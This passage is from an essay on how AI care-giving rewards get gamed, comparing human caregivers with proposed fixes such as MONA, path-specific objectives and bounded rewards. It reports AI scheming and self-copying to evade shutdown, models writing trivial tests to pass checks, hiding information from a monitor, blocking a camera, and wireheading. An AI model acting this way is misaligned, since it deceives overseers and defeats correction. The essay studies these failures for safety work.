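Byrnes expects that last requirement to fail. An agent that plans well prepares for obstacles, much as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed brings a packed lunch. If its developers would stop it from doing something it wants to do, a good plan allows for that too. The agent might make copies of itself elsewhere so that they can't switch it off. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes argues that almost every reward in the research literature would eventually produce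 an agent that pretends to cooperate while looking for opportunities to misbehave.

Even when agents don't plan around correction, designers can remove only the failures they see. If the designer in the example of 1,000 policies catches nine exploits out of ten, about one policy in 10,000 is an undetected exploit. The best of ten policies is then an exploit only 0.1% of the time, but the best of 10,000 still is 63% of the time, and every exploit that gets through is one the designer can't recognise. Byrnes has a similar worry about early warning signs. He expects developers to train away clumsy attempts at deception, congratulate themselves and carry on.

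His argument assumes that the agent still wants something its developers would object to by the time it can outwit them. If years of correction had given it good aims, it would have no reason to plan around its developers. Byrnes complains that we don't yet have strong reason to trust any plan for producing such an agent. The theorems don't settle this, since none of them describes what a particular agent will come to want.

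### The claim that survives

Almost every prosocial reward can be gamed under Skalse and colleagues' definition, but the definition covers even rewards whose worst failure is somebody losing one point. Nobody has proved the much stronger claim that every such reward will lead a capable agent to harm people. Each theorem that comes close relies on a fixed reward, nearly unlimited optimisation or unrealistic assumptions about what people value.

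A better-supported claim is that an agent will probably game a prosocial reward if some exploit scores higher than honest help, if its training or planning reaches that exploit, and if nobody detects and corrects the problem in time. Rewards based on people's reactions make the first condition easy to meet, because there is nearly always some way to produce the reaction without the benefit. They also make detection harder, since the victim may sincerely report that all is well. No existing theorem predicts how soon a real system will reach the exploit, which depends on its abilities and on what it has learned to value.

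Most people also learn from rewards, could easily obtain a sedative and would enjoy seeing an unhappy parent smile, yet they don't drug their parents.

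## Why human caregivers rarely drug or deceive the people they love

A mother with a screaming baby and a bottle of antihistamine is in much the same position as a home assistant with a pharmacy account. She feels better when the baby is content and awful when it cries, and the medicine would make it drowsy. If people are moved partly by pleasure at other people's pleasure, something has to explain why she usually doesn't give the baby the medicine. But parents have sometimes sedated their babies, and carers of every kind tell lies, so it helps to look first at what caregivers actually do.

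### What caregivers have done

In the nineteenth century, drugging babies was common. By one estimate, shops in the English city of Coventry sold ten gallons a week of Godfrey's Cordial, a syrup containing opium. This was enough for 12,000 doses, and about 3,000 children under two were taking it. In the United States, Mrs Winslow's Soothing Syrup contained morphine, and by 1868 its makers reported selling more than 1.5 million bottles a year. Some of the babies died. Many of the people giving the syrup thought it was a harmless remedy for teething. American manufacturers didn't have to declare the morphine on the label until Congress passed a law in 1906.

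Deliberate drugging of children now looks rare. Shan Yin reported in 2010 that American poison centres received reports of about 160 cases a year in which someone had maliciously given a child a medicine. About half involved a sedative, and 18 children died over nine years. These figures must miss many cases, since parents who give a child an antihistamine to get a quiet evening don't report it to a poison centre. Carers who make a child ill on purpose are rarer still. A British and Irish survey from the 1990s counted fabricated illness, deliberate poisoning and deliberate suffocation together, and found at least 0.5 cases a year per 100,000 children under 16.

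Many parents are willing, however, to give a child a pill that makes the evening easier. In an American survey that Lauren Hartstein and colleagues published in 2023, nearly one in five children aged five to nine had taken melatonin, a hormone that brings on sleep, in the previous month. Their parents were mostly trying to help them sleep, which is very different from sedating children to make them content.

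Institutions sedate far more people. Antipsychotics treat conditions such as schizophrenia, and they also make people quieter. At the end of 2011, 23.9% of long-stay residents in American nursing homes were taking one, according to an official measure that leaves out residents with schizophrenia and two other conditions. By 2025 the rate was about 14.6%, or about 17% when officials added insurance claims to the homes' own reports. Some of these residents have terrifying hallucinations and may need the drug, so the figures don't show how many people staff sedate for convenience. But the drugs raise the risk of death in older people with dementia. Some homes also seem to have gamed the measure by falsely listing residents as schizophrenic. Between 2015 and 2019, the number of residents listed this way without a matching diagnosis in insurance claims nearly tripled.

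Lobotomy, an operation that cut connections in the front of the brain, was more drastic than any of these drugs. American doctors performed roughly 40,000 to 50,000 lobotomies, mainly in the 1940s and 1950s, and relatives often agreed to the operation or asked for it. In 1960 Walter Freeman, who had done more than anyone to popularise it, lobotomised a 12-year-old boy whose stepmother found him unmanageable.

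Caregivers restrict people and lie to them much more often than they drug them. In England, 86% of parents of primary school children let them come home from school alone in 1971, compared with 25% in 2010. Heavier traffic explains some of the drop, but many of these parents are probably more protective than their children's safety requires. Gail Heyman and colleagues found in 2013 that 84% of American parents and 98% of Chinese parents in their samples admitted lying to their children to make them behave. Ian James and colleagues surveyed 112 dementia care workers, and about 96% said they lied to residents.

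People routinely deceive those they care for, usually in small ways. Secretly drugging a relative to make them happy seems to be rare, at least today. But sedation has been common where the drug was cheap, the carer was overworked or thought it was safe, and the person taking it could not complain. Any good explanation has to account for both carers' usual restraint and these exceptions.

### Sympathy reward and approval reward

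In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes describes "sympathy reward" as pleasure when a friend or someone we admire seems to be feeling good, and displeasure when they seem to be feeling bad. He thinks it gives people a motive to slip antidepressants into an unhappy friend's drink, to put the friend in an experience machine, or, in the past, to arrange a lobotomy.

Byrnes says that "approval reward" usually stops caregivers from drugging or deceiving the people they love. This is the pleasure we feel when a friend or someone we admire thinks well of us, and the displeasure we feel when they think badly of us. A friend who discovered the pills would be furious.

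That protection can work even if the friend never finds out, because in people, unlike most artificial learners, merely thinking of something can produce a reward. Byrnes explains this with a spider. Genes can build a brain that reacts to the sight of a big spider, but they can't build a detector for a spider hidden behind the sofa. If only the sight were unpleasant, you would soon learn to close your eyes. But the brain also learns to predict the bad reaction from related thoughts, and the prediction itself is unpleasant. In the same way, imagining a friend's anger is unpleasant even if the friend is asleep upstairs.

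Suppose that a father could put a pill in his grieving daughter's tea that would reliably cheer her up. Seeing her smile would be worth 6 points to him, and her fury if she found out would cost him 40. He thinks there is a 5% chance that she will. If only real reactions counted, the pill would score

6 − 0.05 × 40 = 4,

and he would use it. Now suppose that picturing her face while he stirs the tea costs him a quarter of what her real anger would, or 10 points. The score falls to −6. The numbers are invented, but they show why imagination matters. Hiding the pill better reduces the 5%, but it doesn't reduce the 10 points unless he also stops picturing her reaction.

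Sympathy works at a distance for the same reason. A man who leaves the room where his friend is suffering still believes that the friend is suffering, which is unpleasant. Looking away helps only if he also stops thinking about it. Byrnes notes that people are good at this. They distract themselves, or persuade themselves that the sufferer is an enemy, unimportant, not quite a person or really doing fine. He finds it more puzzling that anybody ever keeps looking. The reasons he suggests include the pleasure of imagining oneself as compassionate, anxiety that pulls one's attention back, and love.

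This is a theory about brain circuits that nobody has yet found, and "approval reward usually wins" mostly restates the fact it is supposed to explain. But the theory fits the exceptions rather well. Approval reward discourages whatever the people we admire would condemn, and they have not always condemned drugging people or cutting into their brains. António Egas Moniz won a Nobel Prize in 1949 for inventing the lobotomy. A father who agreed to one for his daughter that year could imagine the country's most respected doctors approving. A Victorian mother may have heard about the cordial from her neighbours. And some parents who invent a child's illness appear to do it for the attention and praise hospital staff give a devoted mother, in which case approval drives the harm.

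The theory also explains why lies are so common. Colleagues in a dementia unit generally approve of a kind lie, and the resident who hears it will probably never find out.

### Helping when it is easy to leave

Long before Byrnes claimed that people could simply escape from someone's suffering, Daniel Batson tested that idea. In an experiment that Batson and colleagues published in 1981, 44 women at an American university each watched another student, Elaine, apparently receive electric shocks. Elaine, who was acting, reacted badly and explained that she had once been thrown onto an electric fence. The experimenter then asked each woman whether she would take the remaining shocks in Elaine's place.

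Half of the watchers could leave after two rounds of shocks, while the other half would have to watch the rest. The researchers also led half of the watchers to believe that Elaine had interests and values much like their own, expecting this to increase empathy. The table shows how many offered to take her place.

| | Free to leave | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed unlike them | 18% | 64% |
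| Elaine seemed like them | 91% | 82% |

Most women who felt little in common with Elaine left when they could, as you would expect if they wanted to end their own discomfort. Those who felt she was like them stayed and helped. Each group had only eleven women, so the exact percentages are imprecise, but the difference in the left-hand column is very large.

The empathetic women might have helped because they expected the memory to keep upsetting them at home even if they left the room. Eric Stocks and colleagues tested this in 2009 by leading some people to expect that they would soon forget the person in need. Those who felt empathy still helped. Others have argued that such helpers want to avoid looking callous. In a 1986 study by Jim Fultz and colleagues, students read notes from a lonely woman and could offer to spend time with her. Those who empathised offered more time even when they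 believed that neither she nor the experimenter would know what they had decided.

This kind of help evidently doesn't require approval from real people. Byrnes could reply that the students imagined how they would look to somebody, but it is hard to think of an experiment that would rule this out, which is a weakness in his theory.

None of these experiments offered a shortcut, such as a pill to make Elaine enjoy the shocks. A study by Mark Sibicky and colleagues (1995) comes closer, because participants could make a partner's task easier by giving hints. When they knew that too many hints would hurt the partner later, those who felt more empathy gave fewer. So empathy can make people withhold immediate relief for someone's longer-term good, as a parent does when letting a child cry through a vaccination. But empathy can also lead people to favor someone unfairly. In a later study, Batson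 and colleagues (1995) let people move a sick girl up a waiting list, ahead of children who needed treatment more. Of those who had been asked to imagine her feelings, 73% moved her up, compared with 33% of the others.

### Caring through imperfect signals

Turner used the example of his brother to challenge the argument that a machine with a slightly wrong idea of what people value will eventually ruin everything, because the more options it searches, the more likely it is to pick one that only looks good.

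Turner said that if imperfect motives lead to disaster, he ought to be a danger to his brother. He cares about his brother's happiness, but his understanding of what his brother wants is surely flawed. Yet he was confident that if he became much more intelligent, he wouldn't create a future that his brother would bitterly regret, and he would trust his brother with the same power over him. Billions of people care about one another in similarly imperfect ways. He concluded that something is wrong with the argument. He also pointed out that he wouldn't rate a trillion plans and choose the highest-rated one, because he knows how badly that procedure works.

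One reply to Turner is that evolution favoured people who looked after their relatives. He answered that this explains where the mechanism came from but not how it works, which is what we need to know. A better reply is that introspection can't settle what Turner would do with such power. He expects that he would notice if he drifted away from what his brother wants, but his ability to notice is imperfect too. People have also been sincerely wrong about what is good for others. Many loving parents in the past beat their children for the sake of their souls, and others learned better partly because their victims objected.

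Turner later called his presentation somewhat confused, though he stood by the main point. He is right that imperfect caring isn't automatically disastrous. But his billions of examples are all people with limited power who consider only a few options. The father in the example might think of five ways to comfort his daughter, and if one of them is the pill, he dismisses it without calculating anything. An agent that considered ten thousand ways might not so easily dismiss every option like the pill.

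### Loving one person in particular

Sympathy reward has an odd implication that Byrnes doesn't discuss. A mother who wanted only to be near a child who seemed happy would gladly exchange her miserable son for a stranger's cheerful one, and nobody thinks of that as love. Nozick wrote in 1989 that people in love don't look to "trade up" to someone with more of the same good qualities, and this is even truer of parents.

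*The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis*, an essay posted on an internet forum, suggests a different reward that comes closer. Someone who loves you enjoys the thought of your getting what you want, and the thought that you exist. This gives the father a reason not to drug his daughter's tea, because she wants to grieve for her husband and doesn't want to be drugged. It gives him less reason to avoid steering her preferences, because if he could bring her to want something easier to provide, those preferences would be satisfied and she would still exist.

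A loving parent also responds to far more than a smile. Some birds feed a cuckoo chick in their nest because it triggers their feeding response, even though it looks little like their own young. *How evolution succeeds and fails at value alignment*, another forum essay, argues that human mothers are harder to fool because many cues reward them, some simple and some complex. No single missing cue stops a mother from caring for her child.

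That might help explain why sedation is unattractive to someone who spends all day with a baby. Opium stops the crying, but a drugged baby also feeds badly, doesn't babble and doesn't look back at you. A British public health report of the 1860s described infants on opiates who "shrank up into little old men". A mother watching her baby closely sees that something is wrong. A woman paid to mind a dozen babies while their mothers work at the mill, or a nurse on a night shift with 40 residents, mainly notices that the room is quiet. No experiment tested this inference from the record, but it fits the fact that sedation has been common where one carer looks after many people.

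### A carer with nobody to answer to

Ordinary caregivers have limited power, and other people watch them. A doctor weighs the baby, and a grandmother comments on how it is cared for. The child will also grow up and may one day ask what its parents gave it. A care home resident with advanced dementia can't question the staff later, which may be one reason why staff sedate and deceive residents more freely than parents sedate children.

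Some evidence suggests that people behave better when they are watched. Antipsychotic use in American nursing homes fell by more than a third after the government began a campaign against overuse and published each home's figures, although false diagnoses probably account for some of the fall. In a 1994 experiment by Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues, people could share $10 with a stranger, and not even the experimenters could tell how much each person gave. Nearly two-thirds gave nothing, a much larger proportion than in ordinary versions of the experiment. Because these were strangers, the result is weak evidence about how people treat those they love, but it suggests that much everyday decency depends on somebody knowing about it.

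In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes considers what would happen if a far more powerful machine had copies of these two human drives. He thinks sympathy reward alone would be a disaster, because a machine that wanted only for people to feel good might strap everyone to tables and attach heroin drips. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether approval reward would still restrain the machine, and he argues both sides.

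The pessimistic argument starts from Byrnes's own honesty. When he is tempted to say something untrue, he pictures himself being caught and ashamed. He can picture this because it could happen. A machine clever enough to make discovery practically impossible might find the idea of being caught as meaningless as a spherical octagon, and then nothing would stop it from lying. In the example of the grieving daughter, the father uses the pill once her imagined anger takes away fewer points than the 6 he gains from her smile. A machine that craved admiration might also rewire people to adore it.

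More optimistically, people also behave well for the sake of observers who will never catch them. Some try to live up to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and they don't try to brainwash the cartoon character into approving of them. Byrnes notices that he worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, but is hardly bothered by annoying someone with an opinion he is sure is right. This suggests that he is protecting his pride in being an honest person. He also mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who he thinks stayed fairly sane and humble while holding great power in Singapore for 30 years.

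One example of a ruler who turned out tolerably is weak evidence, because many others turned out badly. Byrnes himself concludes that some motives of this sort can survive extreme differences in power, but only if they develop in the right way.

Sympathy might slowly override even a lasting sense of pride. A machine that respected social norms but also wanted everyone to feel bliss could gradually shift the norms until they permitted the heroin drips. The optimist replies that a machine with foresight would notice what it was doing and disapprove. He adds that very strong sympathy leads to the drips and very weak sympathy has no effect, so some strength in between should do good without overwhelming the machine's other motives.

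Byrnes says this last argument isn't airtight. One reason to doubt it is that changing the balance between two drives can lead directly from one bad result to another, as it did when a stronger penalty for distress made the home assistant switch from forced sedation to lying.

### AI mothers

In August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Las Vegas that the industry's plan to keep AI submissive would fail. He said that machines much smarter than us would find ways around it (Egan, *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive superintelligent AI*). He wanted developers to give them something like a maternal instinct. "We need AI mothers rather than AI assistants," he said, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *‘They’re going to be much smarter than us’*. Fortune reported his reason,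 which was that a mother and her baby are the only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one.

The psychologist Alison Gopnik, in *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, had already suggested learning from the parents, grandparents and babysitters who raise children. *Recreating the caring drive*, a forum post, proposed studying the mechanism behind such care, in the hope that researchers could copy it and direct it towards people. Events around birth switch on a drive that makes the mother, a powerful agent, attend to the needs of a weak one, and the baby happens to be nearby and to give the right signals.

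The replies to Hinton were mixed. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, disagreed with him the next day and called for AI that preserves people's dignity and agency. Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's chief executive in 2023, preferred to aim for cooperation between people and machines. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said Hinton's idea was a simpler version of his own proposal to build fixed objectives and guardrails, including empathy and submission to people, into AI systems. Byrnes is unimpressed by talk of machines that love humanity. He suspects that, as an engineering problem, love is not very different from sympathy and approval reward.

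Hinton has a point that care is sturdier than obedience. Millions of parents get up at three in the morning for someone who can neither pay nor punish them, and Batson's experiments suggest that people can be truly concerned for someone else even when they could easily leave. But a baby controls its mother by crying, which she finds hard to bear, and soothing syrup worked by stopping the crying. A machine that found human distress unbearable could likewise either remove the cause of the distress or suppress the signs of it. Human mothers mostly choose well today, but they have help from medicine labels, doctors, relatives, and children who grow up to judge them, and a superintelligent mother might have none of these.

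Li's objection goes further, because it applies even if the instinct works perfectly. A good mother constantly overrules her baby about what it eats, where it goes and when it sleeps, and she is right to. But an old man who wants to visit his quarrelsome brother is an adult, and he doesn't want to be mothered. Children also outgrow this treatment, and good parents want them to, but people might never outgrow it if the machine caring for them kept getting cleverer.

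Nobody knows how to build the instinct either, and it probably won't appear by itself in a machine that learns about people. Some researchers have argued that a brain like ours develops empathy by default, because the thought of another person's happiness resembles the thought of one's own. In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes answers that tofu resembles feta, but people who like only one of them soon learn to tell them apart. A learner likewise soon finds out that someone else's meal doesn't relieve its own hunger, and its empathy disappears unless a dedicated mechanism maintains it. A commenter on the essay adds that people can also stop thinking about what someone else feels, with almost no consequences for themselves if that person has no power.

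Hinton has said that he doesn't know how to do it technically. In 2025 he argued that AI mothers wouldn't want to get rid of their instinct, because they wouldn't want us to die. By October 2026 he was asking whether a protective drive could last in a system that can rewrite its own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026). His earlier answer is fairly good, and it is close to what Turner says about his brother, that someone who cares about a person doesn't want to become someone who doesn't. But by the same reasoning, a machine whose real concern is that nobody cries wouldn't want to change that faulty instinct either.

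## Changes to the reward that make gaming harder

A machine may have no reason to correct a faulty aim, so its designers have to get the reward right beforehand. Researchers have proposed several changes that protect different steps between the machine's action and its reward. These go further than the fixes Williams and colleagues tried on their chatbots, which left the faulty reward in place.

### No credit for changing what someone wants

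An assistant that steers the old man towards the sofa earns more reward because the reward counts the new wishes it has given him. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, proposed not rewarding the agent for that gain. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a good reward for it and deliberate interference with it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are an example. The designer draws a diagram of causes and effects, marks the delicate part, and gives the agent credit only for effects that reach the reward without passing through that part.

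For the old man, the diagram has two routes:

action → what he does all day → contentment score

action → what he wants → contentment score

His monthly score depends on both, with the same invented values as before:

| | He wants to go out | He prefers the sofa |
|---|---|---|
| He goes out | 5 | 1 |
| He stays in | 2 | 9 |

If the assistant leaves him alone, he goes out and enjoys it, which scores 5. If it steers him, he stays in and prefers to, which scores 9. The path-specific calculation changes what he does but keeps his wishes as they would have been if the assistant had left him alone, so steering scores 2. The gain from steering is therefore

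ordinary reward: 9 − 5 = +4

path-specific reward: 2 − 5 = −3.

If, for reasons of his own, he tires of going out, the baseline changes with him, and the assistant can put the television on without trying to persuade him to go out.

In the paper's simplest test, an agent earns 1 point for reaching an ice cream by a long path and 10 points by a short one, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and collects 10 points. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. But if it knocks the person in by accident, it then takes the short path. An assistant that changed the old man's tastes by accident could likewise benefit from the change.

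An AI with no incentive to change someone may still change them. Farquhar and colleagues also simulated a recommender whose users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Their method slowed the drift in users' tastes with little loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time. Tastes still drifted because the recommender showed people what they already liked. The method is safe only if such side effects are harmless, which is hard to prove. Carroll and colleagues group it with objectives that judge outcomes by the wishes a person would have had without the AI, and an AI with such an objective can still make Derek a miserable poet.

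A reward for happiness is harder to repair this way, because treating the man's knee and sedating him both raise the score through his mood. If the designer marks his mood as delicate, neither earns anything. To keep the route from knee to mood and cut the one from sedative to mood, the designer would have to know about the bad routes in advance. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it is often unclear how to divide the real world into a diagram of such routes. Experiments also can't measure these effects over several steps without further assumptions, so a designer may need a good simulation of the man.

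### A penalty for shifting someone's tastes

A penalty on preference change can discourage accidental drift as well as deliberate steering. Carroll and colleagues tested one in their simulation of users whose tastes were points on a circle. The recommender's reward became

value by current tastes + ν₁ × value by initial tastes + ν₂ × value by "natural" tastes,

where natural tastes are those that users would have developed with random recommendations. The designer chooses the weights ν₁ and ν₂, and the researchers counted all three terms equally.

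The long-run recommender's engagement fell by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. The value of its choices rose from −0.08 to 6.21 when measured by users' initial tastes, and from −1.09 to 4.57 when measured by their natural tastes. Some improvement was to be expected because the recommender had trained on these measures, but the experiment shows how much engagement a company might have to give up.

A real platform has to infer users' tastes from their clicks. The researchers therefore trained a model of users on 7,500 simulated sessions and used it to train new recommenders. The penalised recommender did almost as well as before, with a total of 15.52 on the three measures compared with 16.05. The model overestimated the unpenalised recommender's total, at 7.17 instead of 3.36, but still ranked the two correctly. A recommender that searched more extensively might find users for whom the model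 is less accurate, and shift their tastes without incurring the penalty.

The result also depends on the baseline. Carroll and colleagues chose random recommendations as a rough substitute for having no recommender, and they accept that this may penalise harmless changes. Kanwal and Tran instead propose a budget for the gap between what a person wants and what that person would have wanted under a baseline policy. They limit both the gap at each step and the sum of the gaps over the whole period.

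Because the budget limits the sum of the monthly gaps, a lasting change uses up more of it every month. Suppose the assistant introduces the man to birdwatching, which permanently shifts his wishes by 1 point. A total budget of 12 points runs out after a year. If the budget has to last two years, the assistant can stay within it only by making him lose interest in birdwatching.

Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an educational system with a human tutor, and other systems perhaps with minimal intervention. They leave the baseline and both limits open because choosing them requires moral judgements. They also accept that no intervention can be the wrong baseline for someone whose current path involves addiction or violence. In practice, whoever builds the system may make these choices, and a company that sells engagement has a reason to set generous limits.

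### Approving each step in advance

An agent that considers only its next reward has no reason to attempt slow steering, but it may still serve clickbait. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, address this by having an overseer do the looking ahead. At each step, the agent maximises

immediate reward + the overseer's approval of this step,

where the approval reflects how useful the overseer expects the step to be. The agent gets no credit for anything that happens later, and the overseer doesn't wait to see how things turn out.

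In one test, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that was supposed to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivial, so it earned a high reward for bad code. With MONA and the same rewards for each step, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on tests that the researchers had held back. Writing easy tests is similar to steering the old man to the sofa, because in both cases an early action lowers the standard for later ones.

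Another model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide from the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. Ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor didn't detect this. The MONA model didn't do this, and its decisions were about as good as possible without knowing the nationality. In the third test, on a simple grid, an ordinary agent blocked a camera so that it could collect a reward twice, but the MONA agent didn't block the camera.

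The protection depends on giving approval before the outcome is known. Basing approval on what happened after a frozen copy of the model completed the task led the loan model to hide nationality again. This conflicts with an obvious remedy for flattery, which is to let people rate advice after they have seen the results. Such ratings can expose advice that only sounded good, but they also reward an agent for manipulating the results.

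MONA doesn't prevent gaming that takes only one step, such as a flattering reply or a sedative in a single cup of tea, so the overseer has to recognise it. The agent also still gains by persuading the overseer that a bad step is a good one. If the old man is the overseer, the assistant may still gain by talking him into approving such a step, even if it can't gain from a long campaign.

MONA's drawback is that the agent learns only plans whose value the overseer can see in advance. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move, Move 37, that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have marked it down. MONA therefore keeps the limit on discovery that Silver and Sutton wanted to remove. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because those systems could do only limited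 harm. They expected it to become more useful once people could no longer detect what agents were doing.

### A reward that stops paying

A reward for contentment could stop rising above a certain level, just as eating becomes less rewarding once a person is full. The assistant would then gain nothing by keeping the man in constant bliss.

This limits how far the assistant goes but doesn't make it choose honest help. The table shows the scores for the earlier invented choice between help, a lie and a sedative when only part of the rise in the contentment signal counts. The costs are still 12, 1 and 5.

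| Largest rise that counts | Help | Lie | Sedative |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 18 | 14 | 45 |
| 30 | 18 | 14 | 25 |
| 15 | 3 | 14 | 10 |

Helping doesn't come first at any limit, because the assistant now looks for the cheapest way to reach the limit.

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested a bounded reward. A standard learning agent moved around small grid worlds with three needs: to see new views, pick things up and open doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew over time unless the agent relieved it. The total drive D was the sum of the squares of the needs, so it started at 0.75, and the reward at each step was the fall in D. Over an episode, the rewards add up to

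(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … = D₀ − D_T ≤ 0.75.

Solving the task earned up to 1 point more. Some agents also had an action that reset all their needs to zero, a simple way to wirehead themselves.

| Task | Agents that solved it without the reset | Agents that solved it with the reset |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey: fetch a key, unlock a door, reach the goal | 71 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| KeyCorridor: fetch a key, unlock a door, pick up a ball | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

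The agents gave up on the task even though solving it would have earned them more reward. On every one of 200 sampled DoorKey layouts, an agent could earn at least 1.46 points by using the reset once or twice and then solving the task, but the trained agents averaged about 0.7. Their behaviour stayed close to random. They used the reset on 6% to 27% of steps, compared with 14% for an agent that chose entirely at random. The bound limited the reward from wireheading, but the reset still prevented the agents from learning the task.

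One probable reason is that the reset removed useful signals. Picking up the key normally relieved a need and so earned a reward, but an agent that had just reset its needs had little left to relieve. In one DoorKey setting, 20 of 20 agents succeeded with the satisfaction reward and no reset, 11 of 20 with no satisfaction reward at all, and 1 of 20 with both the reward and the reset. With a penalty of 0.1 points for each reset, 20 of 20 succeeded again, but with a penalty of 0.01 only 3 of 20 did.

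These agents were relieving their own needs, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the needs are somebody else's. A similar problem could still arise. If the assistant sedates the man whenever he is uncomfortable, it gets little reward for finding out what is wrong with his knee. A penalty for shortcuts would be harder to apply in his home than in the grid, because Metoyer knew which action was the shortcut, whereas the assistant could use a pill, a lie or something its designer had never considered.

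### A reward for being thought well of

Byrnes thinks that people refrain from drugging their relatives partly because they imagine disapproval, and a designer could try to build the same drive into a machine. Unlike a reward based on a user's thumbs-up, this drive could discourage the machine from secretly sedating a person even if that person never suspected anything. Nobody has reported building such an agent, so the case for it rests on Byrnes's theory about people.

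Byrnes sees some hope in the idea. He strongly doubts it would work in a machine much more capable than people, but he has no proof that it would fail.

Experience could erode the drive. Suppose a machine takes the place of the grieving daughter's father. It gains 6 points from her smile and loses 10 when it pictures her anger. It tries the pill three times while exploring, nobody finds out, and each success reduces the imagined anger by a fifth. The penalty falls to 10 × 0.8³, or about 5.1 points, which is less than the 6 points the machine gains from using the pill.

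The machine could also game approval by flattering or altering the people who give it. It might come to care more about the approval of other machines, including copies of itself, which would be easy to please.

The drive also depends on having good norms to start with. In the comments on *Social drives 2*, Byrnes's main post about the drive, a reader argued that approval can keep people enforcing a norm but that something else must have led them to start enforcing it. The reader pointed out that people punish even harmless violations, such as wearing unfashionable clothing. A machine with this drive for approval might therefore adopt pointless or cruel norms as readily as kind ones.

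### Written principles

Another approach is to describe good conduct in words and train a model to follow the description. In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe how the company wants its Claude models to behave. They mostly prefer judgement to strict rules. They worry, for example, that a model required always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations might learn to care more about covering itself than about the person.

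Several of the principles apply directly to the home assistant. Under these, Claude should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and consider their long-term flourishing "without being paternalistic or dishonest". If someone wants to do something legal that endangers only themselves, Claude should generally favour their autonomy, which would rule out hiding the man's tablet in his marmalade.

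*Claude's constitution* says that Claude should not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass someone's reason. It suggests testing whether Claude would be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing the person. The assistant that starts another episode just as the man reaches for his coat would probably fail this test. Claude shouldn't tell white lies either, so it couldn't invent the all-clear from the hospital. Anthropic's post introducing the document, *Claude's new constitution*, mentions the difficulty of balancing honesty with compassion.

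Under one standard, relying on an AI is acceptable if the person would endorse that reliance on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. Claude can also give emotional support to someone who relies on it for that, but it should care about whether they have other people to turn to. This standard is weaker if the AI has already changed what the person would endorse.

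Principles like these apply to the action itself, so a lie violates them even if it makes the user smile. But the company still has to train the chatbot to follow them. If a second model grades replies against the principles, its grade becomes a new proxy, and the chatbot can exploit the grader's mistakes. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document.

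In *BMMS*, Rhodes and Singer (2026) tested how well models follow such documents. They wrote four prompts for each rule, ranging from a direct request to one that pressed the model to break the rule. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, broke 70.7% of the strict rules that applied to it in OpenAI's specification. Two Claude models broke 0.0% and 9.1% of the strict rules that applied to them in Anthropic's specification.

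This is encouraging for Anthropic but weak evidence that writing a constitution prevents manipulation. The judge was a Claude model. Two judges from other companies ranked the models in the same order, though a model's overall score could differ between judges by up to 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. After adjusting for the difficulty of each document, Rhodes and Singer found no clear sign that models did better on their own maker's rules. They also included only rules that a model could break in a single response or action, so the test would miss an assistant that made someone dependent on it over months.

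### Matching remedies to failures

The table also includes joint empowerment, which Yang and colleagues tried as a protection for bystanders.

| Failure | Remedy | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately changing what someone wants | Path-specific objective | Wishes change as a side effect |
| Letting someone's tastes drift | Penalty on preference change | A poor baseline, or wrong estimates of what people want |
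| Preparing a trick several steps ahead | Approval of each step in advance | One-step tricks, and persuading the overseer |
| Going to extremes for more reward | Bounded reward | Cheap shortcuts that reach the limit |
| Lying or drugging in secret | Approval reward | The agent learns it won't be caught, or alters its admirers |
| Flattery, dependence and paternalism | Written principles | The agent exploits mistakes in how its training applies them |
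| Shutting out a bystander | Joint empowerment | The user gets less help, and the bystander may still lose out |
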